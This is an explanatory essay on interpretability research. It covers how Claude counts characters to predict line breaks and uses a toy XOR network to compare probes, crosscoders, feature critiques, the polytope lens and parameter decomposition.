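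Attention heads then compare the count with the line width, which Claude stores on the line-break tokens rather than the current token. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The weights of a "boundary head" twist the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The matching directions then have a cosine similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends to the last line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

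A simplified version with circles shows why the curve helps. Each character takes up 6 degrees, for both counts and widths, and a head adds 30 degrees to the count. A count of 45 lands at 300 degrees, the same angle as a width of 50, so their dot product is 1. A count of 30 lands at 210 degrees, so its dot product with that width is 0. A count of 35 matches a width of 40, so the head detects "five characters left" at either width. If counts and widths were lengths along a line, the head could only multiply them. A count of 45 would score higher with a width of 60 than with a width of 50, even though the wider line has more room left.

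In this example, one head can't distinguish a full line from a line with ten characters remaining, because its score is 0.87 in both cases. A second head that adds 60 degrees gives 0.5 for the full line and 1 when ten characters remain. Claude also has several boundary heads with different offsets. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but the others vary most between 5 and 15 or between 10 and 20. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the sum of these outputs forms a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values.

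The model's late layers represent the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary that Gurnee and colleagues fitted to average activations predicted line breaks in real text with an AUC of 0.91. Some of the error comes from Claude's uncertainty about the next word.

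### How several heads build the count

The count also comes from several heads. At the start of a line, each of the important heads in layer 0 attends to the last line break. After some number of tokens, which differs by head, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. Tokens average about four characters. If a head switches after 5 tokens and can cover 10, it contributes evidence for a count near 20 while it attends to the line break, and near 60 once the line break is out of its range. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

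The output of each head in layer 0 lies almost along a single ray, but the sum of these outputs is curved. Heads in layer 1 use this sum as a rough estimate of the count and produce a sharper one. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Attention heads have about four times as much effect on the count as the MLPs.

The researchers tested this account with interventions. Deleting the count's main directions in one early layer raised the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" text, they also subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter the predicted line break, but because they edited three layers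 at once, it is unclear whether editing one would be enough.

A third test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. In records of code changes, the string "@@" marks a place where a line count might restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting it into the "aluminum" text drew those heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most lowered the original probability of 0.79 only moderately. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly code delimiters, and strings that drew more attention away from the line breaks had a larger effect. This is good evidence for the role of the heads, because a description of the curve alone wouldn't predict the effect.

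The exact shape of the curve is less certain in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) removed the directions of a fitted helix at layer 5 of another model. This had little effect on line breaks within the main range of widths, but errors grew on wider lines. The activations also matched the helix poorly over counts from 20 to 300, with alignment scores between 0.18 and 0.34 for the three versions of the model. A helix may therefore be only part of what that model uses.

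### Features or a curve?

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the circuit with probes and interventions but made little progress. They were looking for a single quantity that mixed the count with the line width, and they didn't expect the width to be only on the line-break tokens. They found the separate quantities using an attribution graph built from crosscoder features. Ten features cover the count. For example, one responds to counts from about 35 to 55, and another to counts from 45 to 65. Together they reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

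The features show which quantities the model computes and which of them influence the prediction, without anyone having to name the quantities beforehand. They are also the only description available for steps such as choosing the next word. But they are a poor way to explain the comparison of count and width, because they turn a boundary head, which is a single twist of the curves, into a long table of interactions between count features and width features. The geometry also explains why one head isn't enough. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there would be others.

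Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax". Avoiding it takes a lot of work, and they managed it only because character count is an obvious quantity to plot. The quantity is not always obvious from the features. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that sparse autoencoder features in open models track the position in a line, but that automatically generated labels often leave out their role in counting.

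Before the boundary heads compute how many characters are left in the line, the character count and the line width are on different tokens. Afterwards, several heads have each written part of the answer. Researchers disagree about whether a concept like "characters left in the line" belongs to one layer, to several layers, or to the mechanism that computes it.

### A network to test the answers on

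These answers are easier to compare in a network with three layers. Layer 1 holds two bits, $A$ and $B$. Layer 2 holds only their sum, $S$. Layer 3 computes the XOR of $A$ and $B$ as $X = \mathrm{ReLU}(S) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S - 1)$, and a later neuron activates when $X$ is above 0.5.

| $A$ | $B$ | Layer 1 | Layer 2, $S$ | Layer 3, $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
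| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Layer 2 no longer distinguishes (1, 0) from (0, 1), but it still determines the XOR, which is true only at the middle value of $S$. A single threshold on $S$ classifies at most three of the four inputs correctly.

### In the activations of one layer

Researchers who use probes and sparse autoencoders usually locate a concept in a layer's activations, in a form that later layers can read. One of them defended this in the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a critical essay from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The researcher argued that a layer's activations are a very good place to start because they form a fairly simple space containing everything the model needs for its prediction.

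The condition that later layers can read the concept is essential because almost every layer preserves all the information in the input in some form. But the condition must also limit how much computation reading can take. If later layers can use only a weighted sum, the XOR is at layer 3, but if they can use one MLP, the XOR is at all three layers, because an MLP can also compute it directly from $A$ and $B$.

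Interventions don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose layer 2 also holds other information, orthogonal to $S$. Copying $S$ from a source run into a base run always gives the base run the source's XOR. For example, if the base has $S = 1$ and the source has $S = 2$, the swap changes $X$ from 1 to 0, the source's XOR. An interchange intervention on a single direction therefore scores perfectly for the XOR at layer 2, although a linear probe on the same direction fails.

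Both results are correct, because the swap transfers the sum and layer 3 then converts it. As in the earlier two-bit example, whether the sum or the XOR is the better candidate for a layer 2 feature depends on what else in the network uses the sum.

This answer also doesn't distinguish a form that later layers could read from the one they use. For example, a linear probe can read the character count as a number, but the boundary heads use the shape of the curve.

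### In a feature that extends over layers

Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders, argue that several layers can build one feature together, so the feature's location is described by its strength at each layer. This suits the character count, which is rough after layer 0 and more precise after layer 1. Choosing either layer as the count's true location would be arbitrary.

In the XOR network, the profile depends on the data. Suppose we fit a single feature that is active when the XOR is true. The vector it writes to each layer is the average activation when the XOR is true minus the average when it is false. The table gives the length of that vector when the bits are independent.

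| How often each bit is 1 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1 |

When bits $A$ and $B are often 1, the XOR feature seems to appear suddenly at layer 3. When they are rarely 1, it seems to be present from the start, even though the network's weights are the same, because the bits are almost never both 1 and their XOR is nearly the same as their sum. A full dictionary with separate features for $A$ and $B$ might remove the XOR feature's apparent presence in the early layers, but whether training keeps all three features also depends on how often each is active.

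The hypothesis mentioned earlier, that networks store basic features linearly and derive compositional ones in later layers, divides early features from late ones more definitely. Enrico Vompa states it in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* and credits it to work with Tanel Tammet and Mohit Vaishnav from earlier in 2026. On this view, each layer can also refine the estimates from earlier layers. The non-linear steps may come when the network builds its representation of the input, which Vompa compares to perception, or when it extracts an answer, which Vompa compares to reasoning. Deeper transformers should then handle new combinations of features better.

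In the test case, the proposal counts $A$ and $B$ as features at layer 1 and the XOR as a feature only at layer 3, with layer 2 as an intermediate step. This description is sensible, but it fits almost by definition, because unless a researcher lists the basic features in advance, any concept that a linear probe misses can count as one the network hasn't finished deriving. To test the proposal fairly, a researcher would list the basic features first and then block a middle layer. If the proposal is right, the compositional concept should disappear while the basic features stay readable.

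Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. The experiments in the same work use sparse autoencoders that read features in several rounds instead of one. On the image model CLIP, 16 rounds of correction raised the share of variance explained from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the same method did not change that share. Replacing the model's activations with the method's reconstruction raised prediction loss by 0.132, compared with 0.100 for a single round. Another method, which finds one feature at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next, reduced the increase to 0.041. Some features therefore seem easier to recover step by step. But these methods run outside the model, so the results are only weak evidence that the model's own layers work step by step.

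### In the mechanism, with activations as its traces

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which are the units that the model's computations use. The essay argues that methods which analyse one layer in isolation are likely to find features of the activations and mistake them for features of the model.

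Suppose a model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as independent, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. A researcher will find the curve in the activations even though no computation depends on it. Studying more layers may not help because, as one reader pointed out, a crosscoder or transcoder would still divide the curve into features even if an MLP only rotates the plane. The same worry applies to the circle of months, which can arise from regularities in text alone.

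Computation also leaves by-products that the network never uses. In the essay's example, a layer of ten ReLU neurons approximates $x^2$, and the next layer reads only one of the ten dimensions. A smaller example is a layer that computes $|x|$ with the neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The next layer reads their sum, but a probe can also recover the unused sign of $x$ from their difference. In a layer that computes 80,000 such functions with 40,000 neurons, by-products and results would overlap, and a sparse autoencoder might not be able to separate them.

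In a third example, the inputs are red and blue squares and circles. Training a sparse autoencoder will favour four features, one for each combination such as "red square", because only one is then active at a time, whereas separate features for colour and shape need two. Later layers may still use colour and shape separately, so the activations of one layer aren't enough to determine which description matches the computation.

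Several readers replied that interventions can identify the features that affect the output. The response was that a direction close to a real feature would also affect the output, and that anyone who uses later computations to choose features has already conceded the point. That seems right, but it makes the argument narrower than the title suggests. The argument counts against studying a layer in isolation, whereas Gurnee and colleagues showed which heads read the curve and what those heads do with it.

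Another reader objected that weights alone can't show whether a model is safe. Someone may understand exactly how a classifier separates A from B, but they can't say whether separating them is harmful without knowing what A and B are. Interpreting a mechanism therefore requires data as well as weights.

### Mechanisms with no matching feature

Lewis Smith's essay on the strong feature hypothesis argues that a network may act on a concept without having a feature for it. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit representations, which are parts of a system that stand for something, and tacit ones, which exist only in how the whole system behaves.

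Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may prefer one move to another because the positions that follow score better on average in a search 200 moves deep. The program stores its choice in a variable, but it may have no variable for the reason. Explicit rules also can't explain everything, because a program that looks up a rule needs a way to apply it. If applying each rule required another explicit rule, the process would never end, so some mechanism has to work without looking up a rule. Circuits may therefore be more fundamental than features, and some circuits may not produce a feature at all.

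The chess example shows that this is possible, though Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model. The argument is weaker for the XOR network because, although layers 1 and 2 have no separate XOR feature, the result appears explicitly at layer 3. Smith accepts that a decision usually has its own variable. Goals and strategies are harder cases because they may affect many decisions without any one variable representing them.

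### Regions instead of directions

The polytope lens is another way to include the later computation. A ReLU neuron is either on or off. For all activation vectors that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons in later layers, the rest of a ReLU network is a single linear function plus a constant. The boundaries between patterns divide the activation space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. On this account, regions carry meaning, and a direction need not have the same meaning along its whole length. Its proponents tested it on image classifiers and language models, and report that polytopes can be used to identify regions with a single meaning and that the density of boundaries reflects differences in meaning.

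In the test case, the neuron that responds to $X > 0.5$ is active when $A + B$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. At layer 1, this range is a band that contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (0, 0) or (1, 1). The XOR is therefore present at layer 1 as a region, but the weights of later layers determine its edges. This account also covers magnitude codes, because moving outward along one direction can cross a boundary.

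Three hundred neurons can divide the space into as many as $2^{300}$ regions, or about $10^{90}$. That is too many to study one by one, so researchers would need a way to group regions that behave alike. Attention and smooth activation functions don't produce exactly linear regions, so this description is approximate for most language models.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms directly in the weights. Its rationale, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, is that training changes the weights, so the mechanisms should be there. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

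$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each part reads the activation vector along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, allowing superposition. For every input, a small trained network assigns each part an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the part by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and checks whether the main network's output stays the same. A part with importance 1 is therefore left intact, while parts with importance 0 must be removable, wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output.

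When the XOR network is given the input (1, 1), halving the weights of layer 2 changes $S$ from 2 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the output depends on those weights. Deleting them all changes $S$ to 0 but leaves the output at 0, so a test that used only full removal would miss this dependence.

Each of the three weight matrices in this network already reads and writes along one direction, so each can count as a single part. The weights that add the two bits and the weights into layer 3's two neurons matter whenever at least one bit is 1. The weights out of those neurons matter only when exactly one bit is 1, because their contributions cancel on (1, 1). Only this last part therefore matches the XOR exactly, though the other two help compute it. By this account, the XOR is in a mechanism that spans layers 2 and 3, and layer 3 produces its result.

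Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a newer version to a whole language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. The method minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

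- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}$ measures how much the output changes when the method shrinks unimportant parts by random amounts.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}$ measures the same for amounts that a search has chosen to do as much damage as possible.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}$ penalises importance, so that the model needs few parts for each token.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}$ adds a penalty for parts that matter on many tokens. Without it, some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation along $v_c$ was strongly positive or strongly negative.
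- $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.

The first two terms guard against lookup tables. A method could create one part for each training example and reproduce every output by switching on only the matching part, but the other parts would interfere when the test switched some of them back on.

The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed, while transcoders used nearly all the entries they had. This is good evidence that the number of parts in use isn't just a result of dictionary size, whereas activation-based methods are often criticized for that dependence.

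Every query and key part examined in layer 1 spanned more than one attention head. One query part and one key part together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query part greatly reduced that attention. As with character counting, assigning the behaviour to one head would be misleading.

In a second example, the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after the text "< u , v". The attention parts in layers 1 and 2 both carry information about the open bracket, and layer 2 partly depends on layer 1's output. Removing the relevant output parts of layer 2's attention lowers the probability to 0.02. The model then still predicts some kind of closing bracket, but not specifically an angle bracket. With everything else switched off, 14 parts were enough to predict the bracket. These 14 parts failed completely when a search could switch other parts back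 on, so the full computation involves many more.

The method has serious limits so far. With only the parts of non-zero importance switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A 20-step search for harmful combinations of "unimportant" parts did moderate damage to the output, and a 160-step search destroyed it. Bushnaq and colleagues want much more resistance to such searches, though they don't think complete resistance is necessary, since a search can exploit noise that would never matter in practice. Their method clearly beat transcoders at the same sparsity when each used its standard training objective, but it had no clear advantage when the objectives were matched.

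When several layers compute a concept, the main problem is that each part belongs to a single weight matrix, so researchers have to group the parts into larger mechanisms afterwards. The current method groups only parts that matter at the same token. It could miss the link between the two sides of a boundary head, because one side reads the character count on the current token and the other reads the line width on an earlier line break.
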